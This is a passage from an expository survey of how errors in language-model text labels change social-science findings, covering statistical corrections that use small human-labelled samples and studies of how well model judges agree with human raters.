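The risk was highest near the significance threshold. When the original labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the chance of a false positive approached 70%. This is partly unavoidable, since even good new labels could easily move a p-value from 0.06 to 0.04. But error rates were also high for results far from the threshold.

The accuracy of a model's labels only weakly predicted whether they led to wrong conclusions. In a regression by Baumann and colleagues, all the predictors together explained only 15.4% of the variation in wrong conclusions. Whether the original labels showed a significant difference accounted for over half of the explained variation, the task for about a fifth, and the model's F1 for under a tenth. In one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion for half the hypotheses.

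Prompt style (whether the prompt was detailed and whether it included examples) accounted for almost none of the explained variation. This is compatible with Liu's results. The regression compared prompts that gave equally accurate labels, so it left out any benefit from a prompt that improves accuracy. It also compared broad types of prompt, whereas Liu found large differences between individual wordings.

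Agreement among the human annotators had no significant relationship with the risk. A model that passed the alt-test could still produce wrong conclusions, because the test doesn't check whether the model's errors differ between the groups a researcher wants to compare.

The risk varied widely by task, from as low as 5% for recognizing humour to over 65% with some models for judging factuality, ideology and policy frames.

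### Choosing a result in advance

A dishonest researcher could try many combinations of model and prompt and report the one that gives the desired result. With 18 models and at least five prompts, each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations. At least one combination produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Among hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination missed the effect for 98.1%, and at least one reversed it for 68.3%.

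These percentages sound worse than they are, because anyone who tries 90 times will usually get lucky. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would succeed in

1 − 0.95⁹⁰ = 99%

of cases. The attempts here weren't independent, since they used the same texts, but the calculation shows how much of the danger comes from the number of attempts. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, a false positive was still possible for 69.7% of hypotheses and a false negative for 68.1%.

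The low cost of model labels makes this kind of cheating practical. Labelling 2,000 texts 90 times takes 180,000 labels, which would cost about $5 with GPT-5 nano and roughly $16,000 with people at $0.09 per label. A reader who sees only the final prompt can't tell whether the researcher tried one prompt or 90. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report results for every combination they tried.

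### Fourteen published studies with new labels

In 2025, Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu did a similar test on published political science analyses, using 15 models to re-label the data from 14 studies in five leading journals. According to a reader's summary, *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, the models produced more than 300 million labels, which changed the original conclusions 37% of the time. The same reader explains in *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time* that a conclusion counted as changed if the estimate's sign or significance differed. The 37% therefore includes effects that only stopped being significant, as well as complete reversals.

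The labels themselves differed widely. Depending on the model or the task, agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 between the models and the original labels, and from 0.16 to 0.69 among the models. In a series of posts about the study, Yang (2025) reported that models agreed more with the original labels when they agreed more with each other. Adding examples to the prompt made labels only slightly more reliable, and changing its format had a small effect. In this study, the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the prompt.

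Yang and Wang later showed in detail how this can happen by re-analysing a trial of writing lessons in 30 American elementary schools. The published effect, based on trained raters' scores of the pupils' essays, was 0.44. Eight models scored the same essays with the same rubric. Each model's scores showed a significant improvement, but its size ranged from 0.19 with Olmo 3 7B to 0.35 with Gemma 3 27B. GPT-OSS-120B's scores correlated most strongly with the human ones (0.73), but Gemma's scores, with a correlation of 0.65, gave an effect closer to the published one.

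Every model's estimate was lower than the human one. This could be because random errors spread out the models' scores, which makes a standardized effect look smaller even if the models scored both groups of pupils by the same standard.

In the other study, crowd workers had labelled who was held responsible in each item of economic news on Russian state television. The published analysis found that the news mentioned Russian officials more often when the economy did well. Labels from some of the eight models, including GPT-OSS-120B, supported this finding, but labels from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave the opposite result. Gemma and GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on half of the items. Deciding whom a report implicitly credits or blames is difficult, so this is probably close to the worst case for disagreement between models.

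### How reliable the original labels were

These studies all compare model labels with original labels that may also be wrong, so when the model labels change a conclusion, that doesn't show whether the model or the published study was mistaken. Yang and colleagues took some of their original labels from people and others from trained classifiers. Nakamura and colleagues found low agreement among their coders, which suggests that new human annotators would also have failed to reproduce many of the original labels.

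Baumann and colleagues treated their original labels as free of error. After they removed texts on which annotators disagreed, alpha averaged 0.91 across the tasks where they could calculate it. That figure is high mostly because of the filtering, and it doesn't show that the remaining labels are right. In about a third of the tasks, each text had only one label, so they couldn't filter texts by disagreement.

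But mistakes in human labels can't explain everything. Labeling the ideology of political tweets was one of the riskiest tasks, even though the researchers used an objectively correct answer instead of annotators' opinions. The evidence on deliberate manipulation doesn't depend on the original labels, because if one prompt shows a significant increase and another a significant decrease in the same texts, at least one result must be wrong.

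The 31% and 37% figures lack a human comparison. Some conclusions would also change if a second team of people re-labelled the same texts, so only changes beyond that human rate could count against the models. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, make a similar objection to earlier work by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who found that crowd workers' labels varied less over several months than those of most language models. That study compared several models with a single pool of workers. A fair test would use several pools, or several teams of research assistants.

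Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) came closer to this design. They took three published articles on economic experiments in which participants exchanged messages, and compared the original labels for those messages with new ones from research assistants and from language models. The models differed from the assistants no more than the assistants differed from the original annotators, and the models' labels mostly led to the published conclusions. In some cases, though, a model agreed poorly with the assistants or failed to reproduce a statistical result. Three articles are too few to estimate how often that happens, but the similar levels of disagreement suggest that part of the instability in the larger studies would also appear with human annotators.

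### Whether newer models solve the problem

The 31% and 37% figures describe models from 2025 or earlier. Within each model family that Baumann and colleagues tested, larger models generally led to fewer wrong conclusions, but with diminishing returns. Moving from Llama's 1B model to its 8B model reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion by almost 14 percentage points, and moving from 8B to 70B reduced it by another 5.

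Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5-mini and Gemma 4, on three political science datasets that people had already labelled. They ran five models with and without examples, then repeated the same regression with each set of labels.

On whether incumbents ran more negative campaign advertisements, labels from the best models gave almost the same answer as human labels, while those from other models overstated the effect. For newspaper articles about political threats, GPT-5.5 with examples came very close to the estimate from human labels of how threats had changed over the years. Mistral and Llama overstated the trend, and GPT-5.5-mini with examples understated it.

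The third dataset contained tweets by members of the US Congress, and the question was which party was less civil. According to the human labels, Republicans' tweets were uncivil less often than Democrats'. All ten sets of model labels showed the reverse, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them. The models were also unreliable at labeling individual tweets. When its prompt contained no examples, GPT-5.5-mini disagreed with the human label on 48% of the tweets.

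Switching to another of these models would not have revealed the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Across all pairs of the five best combinations of model and prompt, an average of 52% of the tweets that at least one got wrong were tweets that both got wrong. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 13%.

RoBERTa, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on the human labels, gave nearly the same result as those labels. This doesn't prove that RoBERTa was more accurate, because it would also have learned any bias in the labels. If the annotators had been quicker to call Democrats uncivil, RoBERTa would have been too, and the larger models would have looked wrong for disagreeing. The larger models could equally have learned a stereotype about Republicans, and the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

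## Correcting estimates with a small sample of human labels

Errors in a model's labels can change a study's findings, but a researcher can correct the result without finding every error. A validation sample of human labels provides an estimate of how far the errors shift the result on average, and the researcher can subtract that estimate from the result.

### Subtracting the model's average error

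Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method from this idea. For a simple share or average, the formula is

corrected estimate = model's average over all texts − (model's average in the sample − people's average in the sample)

The part in brackets is the model's average error. Suppose a model marks 3,000 of 10,000 texts positive, or 30%. People label a random 200 of the 10,000. The model marks 64 of those 200 positive (32%) and people mark 52 (26%), so the model's share is 6 points too high in the sample. The corrected estimate is 30 − 6 = 24%.

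This is lower than the 26% that people found in the sample. The model marked 32% of the sample positive, compared with 30% of the whole collection, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many positive texts. The correction adjusts for this.

The precision of the estimate depends on how often the model and people disagree. Here they disagree on 24 texts. The model wrongly marks 18 positive and misses 6, if the human labels are right. Counting each of the 18 as +1, each of the 6 as −1 and the rest as 0 gives a variance of 24/200 − 0.06² = 0.1164. The variance of the model's labels over all texts is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The standard errors are then

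with the correction: √(0.1164 ÷ 200 + 0.21 ÷ 10,000) = 2.5 percentage points

with the human sample alone: √(0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 200) = 3.1 percentage points

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. If the model labelled a million more texts, the standard error would still be about 2.4 points.

Survey statisticians have long used this formula under the name "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, without assuming anything about the model's accuracy. They do assume that the model's labels don't depend on the sample, so the 200 texts shouldn't include any that the researcher used to improve the prompt.

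With a poor model, the corrected estimate can be less precise than the human sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by applying only part of the adjustment. In the example, the estimate becomes

26 − λ × (32 − 30)

where λ lies between 0, which ignores the model, and 1, which gives the full correction. The best value depends on how informative the model's labels are. People confirmed 72% of the texts that the model marked positive (46 of 64) and also marked 4% of the others (6 of 136). An extra percentage point of model positives therefore goes with roughly two thirds of a point of real ones, and λ should be about two thirds.

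| Labels used | Estimate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only, 10,000 texts | 30% | 0.5 | 29.1–30.9% |
| People only, 200 texts | 26% | 3.1 | 19.9–32.1% |
| Both, full correction | 24% | 2.5 | 19.2–28.8% |
| Both, with the best λ | 24.7% | 2.2 | 20.4–29.0% |

The model's labels alone give by far the narrowest interval, but this interval does not account for labelling errors and lies outside both corrected intervals. With the best λ, the 200 human labels combined with the model's labels give about as precise an estimate as 400 human labels alone.

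### Correcting a regression

Most studies compare groups or fit regressions instead of estimating a single share. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, designed a correction for regressions in which the label is the outcome. They call it design-based supervised learning, or DSL:

1. A language model labels every text.
2. The researcher draws a random sample for experts to label, and records each text's chance of selection, π.
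3. A second, statistical model learns to predict the experts' labels from the language model's labels and anything else known about the texts. It makes a prediction, *g*, for every text, always using a version that hasn't seen that text's expert label.
4. Texts without an expert label keep the prediction *g*. Texts with an expert label, *Y*, get the value *g* + (*Y* − *g*) ÷ π.
5. The researcher runs the regression on these values.

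If experts label 100 of 10,000 texts, π is 0.01. Suppose the prediction for one of the 100 is 0.7 and the expert labels it positive (1). Its value becomes 0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 0.01 = 30.7. A value of 30.7 makes no sense as a label for one text, but the text stands in for about a hundred that no expert read, and the values are right on average.

The method can correct for errors that differ between groups. In the earlier example of political speeches, a model missed a quarter of the government's attacks on its rivals and none of the opposition's. Experts reading a random sample of the speeches would find some of the missed attacks, and the correction would raise the government's share without changing the opposition's.

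Bad predictions from the second model make the result less precise but do not bias it, as long as the researcher knows π and it is above zero for every text. If experts check only the texts that a model has flagged, or only those on which its repeated runs disagree, the second condition fails. The other texts have no chance of selection, so their errors go undetected.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Egami and colleagues also estimated how common various categories were in 17 of the datasets that Ziems and colleagues had used. Flan-UL2, an open model from Google, labelled about 500 texts in each, and the correction used 100 human labels. The table gives typical errors (root mean squared errors), in percentage points, for four of the datasets.

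| Task | Model's accuracy | Error with model labels only | Error with 100 human labels only | Error with both, using DSL | Model-only 95% intervals that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1% |
| Emotions | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 67% |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0% |
| Hate speech | 36% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 17% |

With DSL, the intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time on all four tasks. For emotions, the uncorrected labels came closest on average, at about 3 points off, but for toxicity they were 35 points off. A researcher who has only the model's labels can't tell which of these two cases a task resembles.

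The correction made the result trustworthy in each case, but it saved few human labels. With the correction, 100 human labels gave an estimate about as precise as 135 would have given alone for misinformation, and only about 104 for toxicity. The correction saves more human labels when the model's labels are better. In a regression on bills in the US Congress, DSL with labels from GPT-3 had a 14% smaller error than expert labels alone, and a 31% smaller error when GPT-3's prompt included five examples.

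### Choosing which texts people label

With a random sample, much of the human effort goes to easy texts that the language model already labels correctly. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) introduces confidence-driven inference, which directs more of that effort to hard texts. The method prompts the language model for a label and then for the probability that the label is right. As human labels come in, it fits a statistical model of how the stated confidence relates to actual errors, and it gives texts with larger expected errors a higher chance of being selected for human labeling.

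Hard texts are then overrepresented among the human labels, so the method weights each text by the inverse of its chance of selection. A text with a 50% chance counts twice, and one with a 5% chance counts twenty times. The method also sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on online requests, headlines about global warming, and political news. In the next table, a gain of 30% means that 500 human labels gave the same precision as 650 would. The comparison method used a random sample and the full correction (λ = 1).

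| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, random sample | Model-only 90% intervals that contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on how polite a request seems | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of words like "we" on how polite a request seems | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between words like "proven" and a headline's stance | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news | 30% | 21% | 2% |
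| Share of right-leaning news | 64% | 61% | 90% |

Agreement with people is a poor guide to the accuracy of the final estimate. For example, GPT-4o agreed with people more on the headlines than on the other two kinds of text (a kappa of 0.57), yet the link estimated from its uncorrected labels was in the wrong direction.

The table probably overstates the benefit of choosing texts by confidence, because some of the difference comes from λ. The random-sample method had no λ to protect it from bad labels, so it could do worse than human labels alone. Baumann and colleagues found only minor differences when they compared ways of choosing texts.

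The approach also depends on the model's confidence being lower when it is likely to be wrong. GPT-4o's stated confidence tracked its accuracy in these tests, but Casanova and colleagues found that models were about as confident with a wrong definition of toxicity as with the right one. Misleading confidence scores can make the estimate less precise than a random sample would, though they don't bias it.

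### How many human labels a model can save

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that, for yes-or-no labels and a simple random sample, no unbiased method can save a larger share of human labels than ρ², the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. In the worked example ρ² is 0.51, so a researcher still needs at least 49% of the human labels it would take without the model, however many texts the model labels.

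Dorner and colleagues mainly studied model judges. Suppose an AI system answers questions, a judge marks each answer right or wrong, and people mark a random sample to correct the judge. Their main result is that if the judge's marks are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the system's answers, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

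For example, suppose the system gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge misgrades 100 of the answers. ρ² is highest, at 0.44, if the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, so that half of its rejections are false alarms. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, ρ² falls to 0.20. A judge that approved every answer would also be correct 90% of the time but would save no labels.

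The savings in labels in their experiments were often well below half. The experiments used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench, in which experts compare chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no marks, savings exceeded half only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Savings rose when the judge gave probabilities instead. Llama 3.1 405B then saved slightly more than half of the labels when it judged Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate.

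A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the system it marks can save more human labels. If it makes half as many mistakes, it can save up to three quarters of the labels. A judge could be this accurate where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where developers have enough data to train a specialized judge. The limit also assumes that every item is equally likely to be selected for human labeling, so it doesn't contradict the larger savings that Gligorić and colleagues found for some quantities.

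The same mathematics applies to ordinary text labelling, where the limit of one half holds whenever the model is no more accurate than always giving the most common label, as is typical for rare categories. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 texts mentioned gun control. The model was 95% accurate, while answering "no" every time would have been 98% accurate. ρ² is 0.23, so the model could replace less than a quarter of the human labels needed to estimate how common the topic is.

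Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit also applies to any other imperfect substitute, including crowd workers who stand in for experts.

### Fewer false positives, more missed effects

A corrected estimate is right on average but less certain than one that ignores labelling errors, so a real difference is easier to miss. Suppose the true share of positive texts is 29% in one group and 23% in another, with 1,000 texts in each. The model misses 12% of positive texts and wrongly flags 12% of the others, roughly as in the worked example. The model's labels alone would give a gap of about 4.6 points with a standard error of 2.1, which is just significant. With 100 human labels per group, the full correction restores the gap to 6 points on average, but the standard error rises to 5.3, so most such studies would find no significant difference.

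Baumann and colleagues measured this trade-off on their 2,361 hypotheses, using between 25 and 1,000 human labels. Replacing the model's labels with human ones where available, without a correction, left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. Confidence-driven inference reduced it to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also reduced it considerably. But the corrections missed or reversed true effects far more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points.

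Using only the human labels worked surprisingly well. With 100 of them, the false positive rate was around 10%. With 1,000, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used model labels. Adding labels from a strong model reduced the overall risk only when there were very few human labels.

This seems to conflict with the theory that a well-chosen λ makes the correction at least as good as human labels alone, but the theory describes large samples, and a correction estimated from 100 labels may add its own errors. The comparison also favoured human labels, because Baumann and colleagues included tasks in which the sample covered up to 70% of the texts. They judged conclusions against the full set of human labels, and a sample that large will nearly always give the same result as the full set. In a collection of 100,000 texts, 1,000 labels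 would cover only 1%.

They recommend human labels alone or confidence-driven inference when a false positive would do the most harm, such as when claiming a new discovery. When missing an effect would be worse, as in some replication studies, they suggest the uncorrected mixture. This is risky because about a third of the tests where no real difference exists would still appear to show one.

Human labels also help in choosing a model. Picking whichever of the 18 models did best on the human sample reduced the overall risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

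### Texts without a single right label

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth, which doesn't work for texts with more than one defensible label. For such texts, Nakamura and colleagues calculate a range of results, which they call "ambiguity-aware bounds", using disagreement between models as a sign of ambiguity.

Suppose several models label 10,000 texts. They all label the same 2,200 positive and the same 7,000 negative, but their labels differ on the other 800. If either label is reasonable for each of those 800, the share of positive texts is anywhere from 22% to 30%. Adding more texts of the same kind won't narrow that range, but a clearer codebook can, by settling how to label some of the 800.

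The range for a difference between two groups is wider than the range for either group. If one group's share is between 24% and 32% and another's is between 18% and 26%, the first group's share could be anywhere from 14 percentage points higher to 2 points lower, so the researcher can't say which group has the higher share. Most codebooks would resolve ambiguous texts in a similar way for both groups, so these extremes are unlikely, but a finding that holds even at the extremes doesn't depend on how those texts are interpreted.

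Nakamura and colleagues apply the bounds last, to cover any ambiguity that remains after researchers have refined the codebook and people have reviewed the texts on which the models disagree. The bounds don't cover mistakes that all the models share, but a random sample of human labels can reveal them.

### When annotators see the model's answer

The corrections also fail if the human labels aren't independent of the model's. Researchers can lose this independence by showing annotators the model's label and asking them to confirm or change it, which ought to be quicker than labeling from scratch.

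*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how language model suggestions affect annotators on subjective tasks with several plausible answers. In a preregistered experiment, 350 annotators gave 7,000 labels across two datasets, with suggestions from two models. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but they did make them more confident. Annotators tended to accept the suggestions, which significantly changed how often they used each label. Using these labels to score language models significantly raised the models' measured performance.

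In the example with 200 texts, suppose the annotators see the model's labels and accept them on half of the 24 texts where they would otherwise have disagreed. They then mark 58 texts positive instead of 52, and the corrected estimate moves from 24% to 27%, halfway back to the model's uncorrected 30%. The estimate is worse, but the researcher sees only signs of improvement. The standard error falls from 2.5 to 1.8 points because there are fewer disagreements, and the model's measured accuracy rises from 88% to 94%.

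AI suggestions can still help people produce labels, particularly when the task is to find facts in a text. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied experts who record events from news reports by working out which articles describe the same event and extracting its details. The experts adopted 60% of the details the AI extracted, and extraction took 25% less time. On its own, the AI was far from good enough to replace the experts.

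The 25% saving contrasts with no saving in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because finding a detail in a long article takes longer than checking one. The experts rejected or replaced 40% of the suggestions, so they weren't approving everything. But the adoption rate doesn't show how many of the accepted details they would have chosen without the suggestions.

Researchers can keep the benefit of model suggestions and still collect independent labels by showing annotators the suggestions for most texts and hiding them for a random validation sample. Fang and colleagues list another option, in which a strong model drafts the reference labels and people verify them. This saves time, and Fang and colleagues advise using a different model from the one being tested. The labels may still lean towards the drafting model's answers, which makes them a weaker basis for correction than labels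 from people who saw no draft.

### Crowd workers who use language models

Hiding the suggestions doesn't help if annotators consult a chatbot themselves. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers had used a language model for a task. They based the estimate on workers' keystrokes and a classifier that detects machine-written text.

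That task was summarizing abstracts, not labelling. A chatbot saves a lot of effort when the worker has to write a paragraph, but much less when the answer is a single click, and copying a tweet into a chatbot may take longer than judging it. Veselovsky and colleagues say it is unclear whether their result extends to tasks less suited to language models, so the 33% to 46% can't be used to estimate how many crowd labels come from models. That share could be much lower, and it is harder to measure because a click leaves no text for a classifier to examine.

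Even a modest amount of copying would weaken a correction. If annotators copied a third of the labels in the 200-text sample from the model that labelled the full collection, about 8 of the 24 disagreements would disappear, and the corrected estimate would be about 26% instead of 24%. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that models often get the same texts wrong, so copying from a different model would still hide some errors, though fewer.

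Gligorić and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using datasets that people had labelled before language models were widely available. A researcher with new texts can't do this. Trained annotators working under supervision cost more per label than an online crowd, but a validation sample needs only a few hundred labels, and it is useful only if people made them.

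## How closely model judges of AI output agree with human raters

AI systems now write many of the texts that need labels. A developer comparing two chatbots needs to know which one gives better answers, but most chatbot requests have no answer key. A program can mark a multiple-choice exam but not a travel blog post about Hawaii, one of the tasks that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave six chatbots in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, and a good blog post may share very few.

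Exams also leave out much of what users notice. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B, a model trained only to continue text, with Vicuna-7B, the same model trained further on about 3,000 conversations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, LLaMA-7B scored 35.2 out of 100 and Vicuna-7B scored 37.3. When GPT-4 graded their answers to open-ended questions out of 10, LLaMA-7B scored 2.74 and Vicuna-7B scored 5.95.

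People can judge open-ended answers, but this is slow and expensive, and developers need new judgements for every new version of a model. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) points out that human evaluations are also hard to repeat. The same raters are rarely available again, and those who return have already seen the task.

### Three ways to grade an answer

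A model judge can score one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 10. This takes the fewest judgements, with 480 scores for six chatbots answering 80 questions. But single scores can miss small differences between answers, and they may shift if the developer changes the judge.

The judge can also choose the better of two answers or call a tie. Six chatbots form 15 pairs, so comparing every pair on 80 questions takes 1,200 comparisons. With 23 chatbots, it would take 20,240. Developers often run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, because many judges favour one position. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and otherwise recorded a tie.

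With a rubric, the judge checks an answer against a list of specific points, such as whether a report names the file an attacker left behind, instead of making one broad judgement. Somebody has to write the list, and a quality missing from it doesn't affect the score.

A reference solution can help a model judge in any of these formats. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. The number of errors fell to 6 when GPT-4 solved the problem before grading, and to 3 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had written without seeing the answers.

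### Stories rated by English teachers

Chiang and Lee gave language models the same instructions and questions they gave human raters. They used 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, a weak OpenAI model from 2019, all written in response to the same prompts. Three English teachers rated every story from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Each cell of the table lists the number for the human-written stories first and the number for GPT-2's second.

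| Quality | Teachers' average | text-davinci-003's average | ChatGPT's average | Alpha among teachers | Tau between teachers and text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.76 / 3.56 | 4.22 / 4.07 | 3.83 / 2.98 | 0.33 / 0.10 | 0.14 / 0.12 |
| Cohesion | 4.29 / 3.19 | 4.54 / 4.26 | 3.55 / 2.48 | 0.32 / 0.14 | 0.18 / 0.14 |
| Enjoyment | 3.78 / 2.59 | 3.99 / 3.84 | 2.44 / 1.59 | 0.08 / −0.21 | 0.19 / 0.22 |
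| Relevance to the prompt | 3.35 / 2.38 | 4.40 / 4.02 | 3.29 / 2.02 | 0.05 / −0.03 | 0.38 / 0.43 |

The last column is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's tau runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.12 means that the teachers and the model put 56% of story pairs in the same order, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. A tau of 0.43 means they agreed on about 72% of pairs.

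Both models preferred the human-written stories on all four qualities, as the teachers did. Two older models, T0 and text-curie-001, showed no clear preference. MTurk workers in an earlier study had also failed to tell the two kinds of story apart, so the better models did well compared with crowd workers. But text-davinci-003 greatly understated the difference, rating the two groups of stories 0.15 points apart on enjoyment, whereas the teachers rated them 1.19 apart.

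The weak agreement on single stories is hard to attribute to the model, because the teachers hardly agreed with one another. Relevance had the highest tau even though the teachers showed almost no agreement on it. One possible reason is that some teachers were stricter than others, which lowers alpha but has little effect on a ranking based on their average.

The test was also easy in one respect. It compared only two sources of stories, and one of them was much worse.

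### GPT-4 on MT-Bench

MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects from roleplay to coding. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six chatbots' answers in pairs. The people cast about 3,000 votes. The table shows how often two randomly chosen judges picked the same winner.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Expected by chance |
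|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| First answer, with ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Follow-up, without ties | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| Follow-up, with ties | 66% | 67% | 33% |

The study became known for finding that, when ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with each other. Excluding ties discarded over a third of the comparisons, presumably including many of the closest ones. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people only about two thirds of the time, which was still about as often as two people agreed with each other.

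Leaving out ties can also inflate the score of a judge that often fails to pick a winner. Zheng and colleagues repeated the test on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots the same question and pick the better reply. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87% of the time and GPT-3.5 83%. But GPT-4's figure covers 63% of the votes and GPT-3.5's only 51%, mostly because GPT-3.5 more often changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. With ties included, agreement was 64% for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-3.5.

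Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the chatbots, from 70% for similar ones to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A test split evenly between close and lopsided comparisons would average about 85%, but a developer choosing between two versions of the same chatbot will get closer to 70%. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with each other on the close pairs, so 70% may be as good as a person would do.

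When people disagreed with GPT-4, researchers showed them its reasoning. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the original votes may have been careless, but annotators in later experiments tended to accept model suggestions, so the 34% doesn't measure how often GPT-4 was right in these disagreements.

### How recent benchmarks check their judges

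Many benchmarks now rely on model judges for their results and include a small comparison with human raters. Three benchmarks from 2026 show how much these comparisons vary.

The *SecRespond* benchmark (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents a copy of a hacked server's disk and tests how well they report what happened and propose repairs. Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints for the benchmark's ten servers. At each one, an agent can earn up to 3 points for finding a problem and up to 2 for planning the repair. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro graded every report, and the benchmark uses the average of their scores.

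To check the judges, one security expert graded ten agents' attempts at each of 60 randomly chosen checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The quadratic-weighted kappa between the expert and the judges was 0.94, and the average difference was 0.15 points. Quadratic weighting counts a disagreement by the square of its size, so on a scale from 0 to 3, a one-point difference counts a ninth as much as a three-point difference. Small disagreements therefore lower weighted kappa less than ordinary kappa. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 3 and the judge was one point off on 15% of them, the weighted kappa would be 0.94 but ordinary kappa would be 0.80.

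This is still strong agreement for a specialized subject. Any two of the judges gave identical scores on only 72% to 75% of checkpoints, so averaging all three may have removed some individual errors. However, the result depends on a single expert, so there is no figure for how closely two experts would agree. The checkpoints also decide much of the judgement in advance, so the result shows that the models can apply this rubric, but not that the rubric covers everything a good response needs.

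In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) sent chatbots harmful requests that combine a picture with text. GPT-4o then labelled each reply in nine ways, including whether it was relevant, harmful or a refusal. Thirty-five annotators labelled 20 samples each, and the researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with the majority vote. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.79 and ranged from 0.63 for relevance to 0.95 for whether the reply used the text of the request. Raw agreement on relevance was 93%, but most replies were relevant, so chance agreement was also high.

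Shi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's judgement is comparable to that of human experts, but they don't report how well the annotators agreed with one another. They checked GPT-4o's harm severity scores only by testing whether it ranked pairs of replies as people did. This supports using the scores to compare chatbots but doesn't validate the scores themselves, which the benchmark averages and reports on a scale of 0 to 100.

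GPT-4o and the human annotators disagreed on about 8% of labels for harmful content. Two of the safest chatbots, Qwen3VL-235B and Claude 4 Sonnet, had harmful reply rates of 11.3% and 11.9%. That gap is so small that slightly more labeling errors for one chatbot than for the other could reverse their order.

### Matching distributions without matching labels

In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning that models write before they answer a harmful request. They sorted each sentence into one of 16 categories, such as explaining away a reason to refuse or breaking a harmful task into steps. Eight annotators, in two groups of four, labelled 691 sentences. Agreement within the groups was good, with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) at 0.74 and 0.80. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled all 56,931 sentences for $22.38, using some of the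 human labels as examples.

To check the quality of Claude's labels, Kakkar and colleagues compared how often each category occurs in the human-labelled subset and in the full dataset. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions was 0.035 bits, where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. They take this as a sign of strong consistency.

Two sets of labels can have the same distribution even if they disagree on every item. Suppose people label sentences 1 and 2 harmful and sentences 3 and 4 neutral, while a model labels 1 and 2 neutral and 3 and 4 harmful. Each label occurs twice in both sets, so the divergence between their distributions is 0.

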